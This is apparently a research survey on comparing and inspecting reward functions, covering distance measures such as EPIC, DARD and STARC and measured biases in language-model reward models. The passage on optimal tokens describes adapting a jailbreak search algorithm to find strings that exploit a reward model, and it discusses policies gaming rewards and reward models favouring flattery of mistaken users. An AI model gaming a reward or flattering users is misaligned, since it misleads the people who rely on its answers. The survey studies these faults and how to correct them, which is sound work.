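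They recommend covering all plausible transitions broadly, without giving weight to impossible ones. Mixed coverage did this well in PointMaze, but they knew where the fault was and had an expert whose route passed near it. Mixed coverage would still miss a fault in a part of the maze that neither policy visits. No test that treats the reward as a black box, including rollouts, can reveal what the reward does on transitions the test never samples.

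### Avoiding impossible transitions

EPIC's second weakness comes from its canonical form rather than the coverage distribution. In the corridor, the average of 1.9 for jumping out of A included a reward of 4 for jumping straight to G, which the agent cannot do. A hand-written rule gives such a jump a sensible reward, but a neural network that has never seen one may output any value. Most of the jumps EPIC uses are impossible in this way. Nyanhongo and colleagues count 10,000 pairs of states in a 10-by-10 grid, where an agent can make only a few hundred different moves.

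Wulfe and colleagues' alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the dynamics to choose more realistic transitions. Its canonical form is

r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S″) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S′, A, S″)]

where S′ is now a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. Shaping cancels as it does in EPIC. The first two averages use only possible steps. The last may not, because S′ and S″ need not be neighbours. For the step from A to B in the corridor, S′ can be A or B, and S″ can be A, B or C. The only impossible step is from A to C, which skips one cell, and the jump from A to G no longer matters.

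Wulfe and colleagues learned rewards by regression and from simulated comparisons in the bouncing-balls task and in Reacher, where a robot arm has to reach a target. These are the distances from the true reward under random coverage, in thousandths:

| Learned reward | EPIC | DARD | True return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls, regression | 690 | 28.4 | 12.0 |
| Balls, comparisons | 697 | 110 | 10.8 |
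| Arm, regression | 182 | 49.7 | 82.3 |
| Arm, comparisons | 165 | 63.5 | 32.8 |

Policies trained on the true reward scored 9.61 with the balls and 82.4 with the arm. EPIC therefore put two good rewards for the balls about as far from the true reward as an unrelated reward, and it ranked the arm's two rewards in the wrong order. To check the cause, Wulfe and colleagues trained a regression model for the balls on correctly labeled random combinations of states, including impossible transitions. The model's EPIC distance was only 14.4. A simulator can supply such labels, but people can't sensibly judge a clip in which a ball jumps across the room.

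DARD has trouble when neighbouring steps earn almost the same reward. Its canonical form subtracts the rewards of nearby transitions, and if these differ by 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the reward model is as large as the remaining difference. In PointMaze, which has this problem, the DARD distance between a regression reward and the true reward was 0.195, while the EPIC distance was 0.0148. Making each time step five times longer, so that neighbouring rewards differed more, reduced the DARD distance to 0.0163. DARD also assumes that the dynamics will stay roughly the same after deployment. If the bouncing balls could later teleport, EPIC's large distances would be a valid warning.

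### Bounding regret from both sides

Neither EPIC nor DARD accounts for S′-redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. Skalse and colleagues propose a family of distances that does, called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). Each distance removes shaping and redistribution from both rewards, divides each result by its overall size so that scale doesn't matter, and measures how far apart the two results are.

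Their main example of the first step, value-adjusted levelling, needs a fixed policy π, which can simply act at random. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s when the agent follows π and collects reward r. The canonical form is

c(s, a) = E[r(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)]

averaged over the next states S′ that action a can lead to. Shaping by Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so it cancels, and the average removes any redistribution. What remains is the advantage of a for policy π.

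On the vacuum cleaner's old rug, the STARC distance between the reward of 1 for trying to cross and the reward of −9 or 11 for the outcome is therefore zero. Flattening the rug makes the distance nonzero, so an engineer has to measure STARC distances again for each set of dynamics.

In return she gets stronger guarantees. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under rewards r₁ and r₂. Whenever r₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

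J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(r₁, r₂)

The left side is what the agent loses, measured by r₁, when training on r₂ moves it from π₁ to π₂. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst returns possible under r₁, and U is a constant that depends on the environment but not on the two rewards. Neither policy has to be optimal, whereas Gleave and colleagues' theorem covers only optimal policies, which training seldom finds.

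Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For some pair of policies that r₂ ranks this way, the loss is at least another constant times the same bracket times d(r₁, r₂). So if the distance is large, some improvement under r₂ would cause a large loss under r₁. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Any other distance with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

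EPIC has neither bound in this form. Suppose two rewards for the never-ending corridor both give 1,000 for jumping straight from A to G, which is impossible. For the step from C to G, the first gives 1 and the second gives −1, and both give 0 for everything else. If all pairs of cells count equally, their EPIC distance is about 0.001 because the 1,000 dominates the correlation. Yet an agent maximising the first reward goes to G, while one maximising the second stays away. Gleave and colleagues' theorem still holds, but its bound depends on the overall size of the reward, which the 1,000 makes large. Skalse and colleagues argue that a loss should instead be compared with the reward the agent could have obtained. The lower bound also fails, because the two rug rewards lead to the same behaviour on the old rug but their EPIC distance is not zero.

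This criticism is fair if the dynamics are known and fixed, but EPIC is meant for comparing rewards when the dynamics are unknown or may change. In a building with a lift from A to G, the two corridor rewards would agree about almost everything that matters. On a flattened rug, the two rug rewards would disagree, and EPIC's distance indicates this in advance. Gleave and colleagues also point out that no reward distance can bound regret from below in arbitrary environments, because regret is always zero where actions have no effect. An engineer who knows where the agent will work should prefer STARC. EPIC is more useful when the engineer doesn't know this, provided that the reward model assigns sensible rewards to steps that were not in its training data.

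Skalse and colleagues tested 223 ways of measuring distance on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for value-adjusted levelling with the same way of measuring size and distance. Changing how size and distance were measured reduced the correlation for EPIC's canonical form from 0.778 to 0.052. The experiment measured regret in the environment whose dynamics STARC uses, the setting that most favours it, and did not test changes in the dynamics.

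In larger environments, V has to be approximated. For the robot arm, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was about 0.9, although the correct value is 0. The estimated distance between the true reward and its negative was 1.7 instead of 2. The estimates put the rewards in the right order, but an engineer who saw 0.9 could not have known that the two rewards were equivalent.

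Nyanhongo and colleagues object that estimating V can take as much work as training a policy, and reward distances are supposed to make that training unnecessary. Evaluating one fixed policy is usually easier than finding a good one, but the engineer has to repeat the evaluation for every reward she wants to compare.

### Comparing rewards from incomplete records

Sometimes there is no reward model to query, only a record of some transitions and their rewards. EPIC's usual approximation adds up the recorded rewards and divides by the number of transitions a full record would contain, so each missing transition counts as a zero. Nyanhongo and colleagues illustrate the effect with eight states and a reward of 1 for every step, which they shaped at random 1,000 times. Shaping should not change the canonical value of a step. The value stayed the same when every transition was recorded, but its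 standard deviation rose to 2.84 when a third were missing and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), published in 2025, uses a longer canonical form:

r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S₁) − r(s, A, S₂) − γr(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²r(S₁, A, S₅) − γr(S₂, A, S₆) + γr(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²r(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₁ and S₂ are states that follow s′ and s, S₃ is any state from which a recorded step starts, and S₄ follows S₃. The first four terms resemble EPIC's, but the potentials of S₁ to S₄ no longer cancel because these states have different distributions. Each of the other four terms removes one of these remaining potentials. Those terms introduce S₅, which follows S₁, and S₆, which follows S₂, but the potentials of both cancel because each state appears twice with opposite signs. Only the last two terms pair states that may not be linked, so most of the steps the formula needs are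 likely to be in the records.

Nyanhongo and colleagues prove a bound on how much shaping can remain under SRRD, relative to the size of the reward. The bound is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. The proof assumes that hardly any steps are missing from the terms that follow the dynamics. It also divides the remaining shaping by a maximum that grows with the number of terms, and SRRD has eight terms while the other two have four, so the comparison probably makes SRRD look better than it is. The experiments are better evidence. On a 20-by-20 grid where agents could move only to neighbouring cells, the records covered less than 10% of all transitions, and SRRD recognised shaped versions of the same reward much better than EPIC or DARD.

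### When nobody knows the true reward

Most of these experiments measure the distance to a true reward, which engineers seldom have outside a benchmark, but engineers can still measure the distances between learned rewards. Gleave and colleagues suggest using these distances to group reward models trained with different data or algorithms. They argue that a larger group is more likely to be right, since several methods reached similar results. An engineer could then inspect one member closely and rely on the regret bound for the others.

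Nyanhongo and colleagues tested whether distances can sort rewards in this way. They learned rewards from the behaviour of different agents in seven settings, including the game StarCraft II and hospital records, and also used hand-written rewards and game scores. They then predicted which agent each reward belonged to from the rewards nearest to it. On the gridworld's hand-written rewards, to which they had added shaping, SRRD was right 75.8% of the time and EPIC 69.3%. On rewards learned with AIRL, the gap was much smaller (86.2% against 84.9%). SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 tests.

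These distances grouped rewards by whose behaviour they came from, so agreement between rewards does not prove them right. Ten reward models trained on the same driving recordings could form a large group because all ten reward braking when the dashboard light is on. Using different algorithms would not help if the fault is in the data, nor would using different annotators who share a bias.

Two rewards can also seem to agree only because nobody examined the transitions on which they differ. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two rewards is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Under random coverage in PointMaze, Mirage was 0.017 from the true reward and the regression reward was 0.036 from it, so Mirage and the regression reward were at most 0.053 apart. The comparison reward was at most 0.086 from Mirage. An engineer without the true reward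 would have grouped all three together, and if she had chosen Mirage, her agent would have failed.

Disagreement between two rewards is more conclusive than agreement. The state-only AIRL reward was 0.572 from the true reward and the comparison reward was 0.069 from it, so the two must be at least 0.503 apart. Even without knowing the true reward, an engineer could conclude from that gap that at least one of them is 0.25 or more away from it. She can't tell from the distance which one is wrong, but she can find the transitions where their canonical forms differ most and ask the user which reward is right there.

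## Inspecting the reward models of language models

An engineer can plot the reward for every transition in a small gridworld, but a language model can write too many responses to a single prompt to list. To inspect its reward model, the engineer has to choose which responses to score or study how the network computes the score. Shaping is less of a problem than in a gridworld, because the reward model gives each response a single score, so shaping can only add a constant for each prompt.

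### From text to a single score

A typical reward model is a language model with a different last step. The network splits the prompt and response into tokens and represents each token by a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer adds the outputs of two blocks to that vector. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block processes each token separately. An ordinary language model multiplies the last token's final vector by a large matrix, which gives a score for every token that could come next. A reward model multiplies it by a single vector of weights:

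r(x, y) = w · h + b

Here h is the final vector at the last token of the response, w holds the weights and b is a constant. If h were (2, −1, 3) and w were (0.5, 1, 0.2), the score would be 1 − 1 + 0.6 + b = 0.6 + b.

An engineer can examine this function without access to the weights by submitting text and reading the score. If she has the weights, she can also trace how the vectors inside the network lead to the score.

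### Scoring every one-token answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) limited responses to a single token so that they could score every possible response. They tested ten open reward models, nine of them from the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard, with the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For each model, they scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer, including fragments of words and computer code. The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

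Even two reward models from the same developer gave very different lists. The one built on Gemma 2 scored "LOVE" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama 3.2 scored "freedom" highest and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of code, but it scored "homosexuals" second-lowest in the whole vocabulary. Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups appear unusually often in training responses that people rejected as unsafe, and that the reward model therefore learned to penalise the words themselves.

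The low scores here seem to penalize any mention of the group, so they don't show that the reward model treats the group as bad. Many tokens that scored low as the greatest thing ever also scored low when the researchers asked for the worst thing ever. A search for low-scoring short answers on the Gemma model found "Jews" for both prompts. A policy trained on such a reward could learn to avoid the subject.

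Christian and colleagues compared reward models' rankings of more than 7,000 items with human rankings from EloEverything, a website where volunteers choose between pairs of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. "Black people" came about 203rd in the human ranking and 6,591st in the models' average ranking. The mean Kendall correlation between a model's ranking and the human one was 0.29, meaning they put a random pair of items in the same order about 65% of the time. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78% of pairs.

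The volunteers were not a representative sample, saw pictures, and answered a slightly different question, so some disagreement between them and the reward models is not a flaw in the models. Disagreement among the reward models is harder to dismiss, because their developers trained them for similar purposes.

The reward models also tended to give common words higher scores. This effect was statistically significant in eight of the ten models for "greatest", ten for "best" and seven for "worst". But positive words are more common in English, and after the researchers controlled for sentiment, the effect was significant in five models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst". The evidence that frequency has a separate effect is therefore good for "worst" but weak for "best".

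A complete search of longer answers is impractical, because a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 17 quadrillion three-token answers. Christian and colleagues instead adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding text that defeats a language model's safety training. It starts from an arbitrary string and repeatedly uses the reward model's gradients to find promising token swaps. On the Gemma model, it found "** LIFE.", which scored 9.4, compared with 4.6 for the best single token. Asterisks mark bold text in Markdown, so formatting may account for part of the difference. When the researchers allowed more tokens, the search found ungrammatical strings of praise.

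The usual penalty for drifting from a reference model discourages a policy from writing such strings, but a high enough score can outweigh it. With a penalty strength of β = 0.1, a string that is a million times less likely than a normal answer under the reference model needs a score only 1.4 points higher to become equally likely under the optimal policy.

### Rewriting a response to change one attribute

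Single tokens reveal little about attributes of whole responses, such as length or tone. Comparing the average scores of responses with and without an attribute can give a distorted measure of its effect, because the two groups may differ in other ways. If negative film reviews contain more typos than positive ones, a penalty for typos will look like a penalty for negativity.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) defines the effect of an attribute as the average change in the reward model's score when only that attribute changes. It approximates this by asking a language model to rewrite each response so that only the attribute changes. But language models also make other changes. For example, GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction.

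Their solution is to rewrite the response twice. Suppose a response y has the attribute. The first rewrite, y₁, removes it, and the second, y₂, starts from y₁ and puts it back. The estimated effect is

r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)

This formula compares two rewritten texts and leaves out the original response, so the rewriter's side effects should cancel. If y lacks the attribute, the first rewrite adds it, the second removes it, and the order of subtraction is reversed.

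In one test, the attribute was whether a film review started with a vowel, which should not affect the score. The researchers added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. A rewrite that changed its first word also removed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate is therefore −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, so starting with a vowel appears to lower the score. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos and also scored −5.6, so the double-rewrite estimate is 0. Over the whole dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the other two estimates moved further from zero.

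The proof that this works needs two assumptions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must change the score by the same amount whether or not the attribute is present. Length may violate the first assumption. A language model lengthening an answer may add useful facts, and one shortening it may drop them. The two rewrites then differ in content as well as length, and the second rewrite does not correct this.

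In real reward models, Reber and colleagues found that length, complexity and helpfulness affected scores much less than the simple comparison of averages suggested. They conclude that reports of length bias may mostly reflect faulty measurement. A reward model designed to reduce several biases of an earlier one also appeared to have improved less on length than the simple comparison suggested. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so the method is cheap enough for routine use.

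### Training a model to explain the scores

These rewrites test an attribute that someone has already thought of. RewardExplainer, by He and colleagues, is a language model that proposes the attributes. It reads a prompt and two responses, one of which the reward model scored higher, and writes short descriptions of behaviours that might explain the gap, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it." The reward model stays fixed while the explainer learns:

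1. GPT-4o writes explanations for 4,825 pairs of responses, and the explainer, a model with 4 to 12 billion parameters, learns to imitate them.
2. The explainer then writes several sets of explanations for each of 4,000 pairs, and the software removes duplicates.
3. To test each explanation, another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the addition raises the score and the removal lowers it.
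4. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, makes explanations that passed more likely and those that failed less likely.

He and colleagues then repeated the two-way test on 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each. For comparison, they tested GPT-4o's own explanations and an earlier method, Contrastive Explanations, that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. These are the percentages of explanations that passed in both directions, with ranges covering three versions of the explainer:

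| Reward model | Fixed list | GPT-4o | Explainer before DPO | Explainer after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 21.1 | 35.6 | 31.8–33.0 | 44.4–48.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1 | 35.0 | 25.5–27.7 | 38.0–41.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2 | 38.1 | 35.9–39.9 | 42.9–45.3 |

Feedback from the reward model clearly improved the explanations, but more than half still failed. The test is also lenient, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. Edits that moved scores up or down at random would pass in both directions a quarter of the time.

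In a second check, a language model read one explanation at a time and picked the response that fitted it better. With the trained explainer's explanations, it chose the response with the higher reward model score 82% to 92% of the time, compared with 75% to 79% with GPT-4o's. This confirms that the explanations describe real differences between the responses, but not that those differences caused the scores.

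The two-way test compares each rewrite with the original, without the double-rewrite correction. Requiring both directions gives some protection, because if a rewriter always improved the text, the score would also rise after a removal and the explanation would fail. It gives no protection when the edit also changes something other than the property being tested. In one example, the prompt was "Why can cattle fly?" and the explanation was that the better response answers directly before giving context. The original response was muddled and said that cattle have wings or the ability to fly. The rewriter added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0, but the edit had also supplied a clear correct answer.

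### The biases RewardExplainer found and their correction

To look for biases, He and colleagues generated explanations for 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They kept an explanation only if it passed the two-way test and the reward model had disagreed with the human label for that pair. GPT-5.5 grouped the remaining explanations into six possible biases. The reward model appears to favour responses that

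- pad the answer with repetition;
- use more formal or technical wording;
- repeat details from the user's own message;
- cover neighbouring topics that nobody asked about;
- sound more decisive than the evidence justifies;
- add precise-looking figures for uncertainty.

The paper illustrates each with an edit to the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy." The formal version, for example, replaces "expect" with "anticipate" and "around" with "approximately". Some of the six are not always faults. A confidence range is useful when someone has calculated it but misleading when the language model made it up.

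The team repeated the search on three reward models and used the biases to retrain each one. For every bias, they had GPT-4o add the biased feature to the rejected response in human comparisons. A second call to GPT-4o checked that the feature was present and that the other response was still better. This left between 528 and 811 pairs for each reward model, which the team mixed with an equal number of ordinary comparisons. A control model trained on the same total number of comparisons, all of them ordinary.

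Two of the benchmarks below test resistance to superficial features and other faults, and JudgeBench tests general ability to judge responses. Each cell gives the scores of the original model, the control and the model trained on the targeted pairs:

| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
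| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

The targeted pairs helped, but the control accounts for 60% to 71% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted pairs account for most of the improvement in the first two models. Skywork barely changed on either benchmark.

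The results by category are less encouraging. The six biases of RM-Mistral-7B mostly concern presentation, so the targeted pairs should have helped most with surface features and style. However, the control scored slightly higher in both categories (86.4 against 83.3 on surface features, and 75.7 against 75.1 on style). The targeted model scored higher on broken reasoning, flattery and off-topic answers. Retraining made the reward model more robust, but it is unclear whether it did so by removing the biases the explainer had named. The benchmarks also test only the reward model, not a policy trained on it.

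### Following the score through the network

The weight vector w is a natural starting point for an engineer who has access to the network. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library that adapts tools for studying language models to reward models, mostly by using w in place of the matrix that predicts the next token. The experiments used two 32-layer reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1. ArmoRM computes 19 quality scores and weights them differently for each prompt, so the library approximates w by the average of 19 vectors.

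The first tool, projection, multiplies the last token's vector by w after every layer, giving a provisional score at each layer for both a preferred and a rejected response. Across about 695 pairs from RewardBench, the gap between the two scores reached half its final size about 90% of the way through Skywork's layers and 64% to 78% of the way through ArmoRM's, depending on the type of pair.

Component attribution splits the score among the blocks. The final vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the blocks added, so

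r = w · h₀ + Σ (w · attention output + w · feed-forward output) + b

where h₀ is the starting vector and the sum runs over the layers. (The formula ignores a rescaling step before the last multiplication.) The input is again a pair of responses, and the output is 65 numbers for each one, covering 64 blocks and the starting vector. In both reward models, the last feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 pairs. This mostly restates the previous result, because the projection after a given layer is simply the running total of the contributions so far.

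A block's contribution can differ greatly from its importance. Suppose an early block detects a false claim and records it in a part of the vector that w ignores. The last block reads this record and lowers the score by 5. Attribution assigns −5 to the last block and 0 to the early one, although the penalty would disappear without the early block.

Activation patching tests how important a block is by changing its output. The engineer runs the network on the preferred response, replaces one block's output with the same block's output for the rejected response, runs the later layers, and measures the change in the final score. Testing all 64 blocks took about 30 minutes per pair of responses.

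Nadaf ranked the blocks by the size of their contribution and by the size of their patching effect, and compared the two rankings. A Spearman correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relation:

| Type of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Attribution therefore failed to predict which blocks mattered, and in Skywork it was negatively correlated with their importance. But each correlation comes from a single pair of responses, so the table summarises only six examples, compared with the 695 pairs used for projection.

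On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the late feed-forward blocks had the largest contributions, 5.6 for the last one, but almost no patching effect. Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, meaning that other parts of the network make up for a missing block, but this cannot explain the result for the last block because no later block can compensate for it.

A better explanation may be how the library aligns the two responses. It copies outputs token by token from the beginning and stops where the shorter response ends. If the preferred response is longer, its last token keeps its original values. The score depends only on that token's final vector, and the last feed-forward block does not move information between tokens, so patching that block would not change the score in this case, however much the block contributed to it.

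The largest patching effects should also be interpreted cautiously. Replacing the first feed-forward block's output changed the score by 30.3, while the average gap between preferred and rejected responses in this category was 6.4. Such a large change suggests that the patch created a mixture of two texts unlike anything the network normally processes. Blurring part of an Atari image raises the same problem. The experiment is a good reason not to treat attribution as evidence of cause, but it doesn't reliably show how often attribution differs from causal effect.

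Nadaf also looked for directions in the network's vectors that represent concepts such as agreement or confidence. The library finds each direction by comparing vectors for texts with and without the concept, and measures how closely it aligns with w. It then adds the direction to the network's vectors and measures the change in score. In Skywork, the change per unit was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the alignment for all six concepts, so the second measurement adds little to the first. Confidence and hedging both raised the score, although they are nearly opposites, so their directions may both reflect some other feature, such as how complete the answer is.

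A sparse autoencoder can find features without anyone naming them in advance. It takes one layer's vectors for many responses and learns to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ plus a constant, where dᵢ is a feature's direction and fᵢ is how strongly it is active. Each feature is then listed with the texts that activate it most and w · dᵢ, its effect on the score per unit of activation. If a feature for apologies is active at strength 2 and w · dᵢ is −0.4, it lowers the score by 0.8. This is approximate because the rebuilt vector never exactly matches the original. For earlier layers, it also leaves out what later blocks do with the feature.

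Earlier autoencoder studies examined language models after RLHF, not the reward models themselves. He et al. cite two newer papers, from 2025 and 2026, that apply autoencoders to reward models. Nadaf's library includes an autoencoder tool, but the planned test of whether a few features account for most of the score had not yet been run.

### Which biases appear repeatedly

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic measurements in *One Bias After Another*, testing an older reward model based on DeBERTa and four recent ones. To separate length from correctness, they wrote a short and a long version of each correct answer to a mathematics problem, averaging 171 and 477 words, and compared both with a wrong answer of about 184 words. To test the effect of hedging, they added "I'm not entirely sure" to otherwise identical answers. To test for excessive agreement, they took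 questions the reward model had answered correctly, added a wrong suggestion to the user's message, and counted how often the model then favoured that suggestion.

| Bias | Reward models | Method | Size | Reproduced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers score higher | DeBERTa | Rank correlation of length and score on RewardBench 2 | 0.61 | Yes, but several newer models penalise length |
| Hedged answers score lower | All five tested by Fein and colleagues | Add a hedge to correct answers | Accuracy falls by 22.6% on average | Yes, also in earlier work |
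| Agreement with a mistaken user | The same five | Put a wrong suggestion in the prompt | 24% to 63% of questions | Yes, also in earlier work |
| Position of an answer in a list | The same five | Move the correct answer | Differences of 2% to 28% | Across models, by one team |
| Style of particular language models | The same five | Correlate score with how typical a response is of each of ten language models | About 0.1 on average, 0.2 to 0.4 for some | Across models, by one team |
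| Words for minority groups score lower | Ten tested by Christian and colleagues | Compare with a human ranking | "Black people" 6,591st instead of 203rd | In two tests by one team |
| Common words score higher | The same ten | Regression on word frequency, controlling for sentiment | Significant in 2 to 8 models, depending on the prompt | Across models, by one team |
| Formal wording, repeated details, extra topics, precise-looking uncertainty | RM-Mistral-7B | Two-way rewriting by He and colleagues | No average effect given | By one team, on one model |

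Length is the most familiar bias, and its direction now varies between reward models. Developers of several recent models had tried to remove the preference for long answers, but Fein and colleagues found that these models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. An engineer who assumed that her reward model favoured long answers and subtracted a length penalty could worsen a bias toward short ones.

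The evidence on flattery also appears to conflict. Nadaf found that Skywork and ArmoRM both strongly penalised flattering agreement with a false claim, but that test used only two pairs of responses. Fein and colleagues tested far more questions on five other reward models, all of which favoured the user's wrong answer at least some of the time.

A reward model's tendency to favour agreement with the user is difficult to correct because agreement is often justified. A reward model from the Allen Institute for AI favoured the user's suggested answer 99.6% of the time when it was right and 58% of the time when it was wrong. Lowering the reward for all agreement would reduce both figures.

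## Correcting and reshaping a reward before training on it

An engineer who knows that her reward model favours long answers, or gives lower scores to hedged ones, can change the scores before training a policy on them. Unlike the rewrites that leave behaviour the same, these changes are meant to alter what the policy learns. Some remove a bias, which changes the ranking of responses. Others keep the ranking but change the scale, so that a policy gains less by raising a score that is already high.

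### Subtracting the part of a score due to length

The simplest correction for length is a fixed charge per character. The right charge differs between reward models, because their scores have different scales. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the effect of length from the scores themselves. They assume that each score is the response's true quality plus a bias that depends only on its length, and remove the bias as follows:

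1. Score a large set of responses and record the length of each.
2. For each length, estimate the average score of responses of about that length. A locally weighted regression does this by fitting a line to nearby points, with the nearest counting most.
3. Subtract this average from the response's score.

Suppose 100-word answers score 2 on average and 300-word answers score 5. A 300-word answer that scores 5.5 ranks above a 100-word answer that scores 3. Subtracting the average score for each length leaves 0.5 for the long answer and 1 for the short one, so the short answer now ranks higher.

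The method needs no new labels or training, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, the average absolute rank correlation between length and score fell from 0.29 to 0.02. The best variant, which applied a fixed penalty before the regression, raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark by 3.11 points on average.

The subtraction is correct only if long and short answers are equally good on average. If 2 points of the 3-point gap between the averages above came from useful content, the engineer should have subtracted only 1 point from the long answer, which would then have scored higher, 4.5 to 3. She can't work out how to divide the 3 points from the scores alone.

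Pooling different prompts causes a second problem. Suppose a factual question has answers of 100 and 200 words, both with a score of 0, and an essay prompt has answers of 300 and 400 words, both with a score of 3. Within each prompt, length makes no difference to the score. But a straight line fitted to all four points rises by 1.2 for every 100 words, so subtracting it introduces a bias towards short answers, with the shorter answer to each prompt now ahead by 1.2. The gap between the two prompts' scores may come from an arbitrary constant that has no effect on the optimal policy, but it still changes the slope of the line. Subtracting each prompt's average length and average score before fitting the line would avoid this.

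### Removing a direction inside the network

Fein and colleagues correct the vector from which the reward model computes its score. They call the method mechanistic reward shaping, though it has nothing to do with potential shaping. To find the direction for length, they run the short and long versions of their correct mathematics answers through the reward model and record the final vector h for each. The direction p is the average vector for the long answers minus the average for the short ones, scaled to length 1. They then remove the part of h that lies along p:

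h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Here α is the strength of the correction, and α = 1 removes that part completely. The reward model multiplies h′ by its usual weights w, so the score changes by −α(p · h)(w · p). If h = (2, −1, 3), w = (0.5, 1, 0.2) and p = (0.6, 0.8, 0), then p · h is 0.4 and w · p is 1.1. Full removal lowers the score by 0.44, from 0.6 to 0.16, ignoring the constant b. To correct several biases at once, the engineer first makes their directions perpendicular to one another so she doesn't subtract any part twice.

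The formula doesn't use the number of words, so she doesn't need to know how the bias grows with length. It also works on one response at a time. But it removes everything that lies along p, including anything unrelated to length.

Fein and colleagues tested the length correction by asking how often each reward model scored a correct answer above a wrong one. These are the percentages before and after the correction:

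| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

In the four newer models, which penalised long answers, the correction recovered some or most of the lost accuracy and barely reduced accuracy on short answers. DeBERTa's accuracy on long answers fell to roughly the level of guessing, because it had relied on the correct answer being longer.

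### Which biases a linear correction can remove

The same method works well for hedging, which had lowered the five reward models' accuracy on correct answers by 9 to 31 percentage points. After the correction, the effect of hedging ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B had almost always scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged one. After the correction, it did so 65% of the time on questions it could answer and 34% of the time on those it got wrong, so it favoured hedging mainly where it was unreliable.

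Full removal can also destroy useful information. In another test, the answers ended with a statement of low, medium or high confidence, and the researchers measured the correlation between the confidence level the reward model preferred and its own accuracy. Full removal raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Half strength left the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B unchanged. The right strength therefore depends on the reward model, and finding it requires questions with known answers.

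The correction works less consistently on position bias. It nearly eliminated DeBERTa's strong preference for certain list positions on some tests, but it had little effect on two of the Skywork models on multiple-choice questions.

A reward model's tendency to agree with the user is hard to correct. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the direction for agreement lowered the model's acceptance of users' wrong suggestions on the BigBench questions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also lowered acceptance of correct suggestions from 57.0% to 16.8% on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, removing the direction raised acceptance of wrong suggestions on mathematics problems from 75.6% to 88.7% and lowered acceptance of correct ones from 96.3% to 27.6%.

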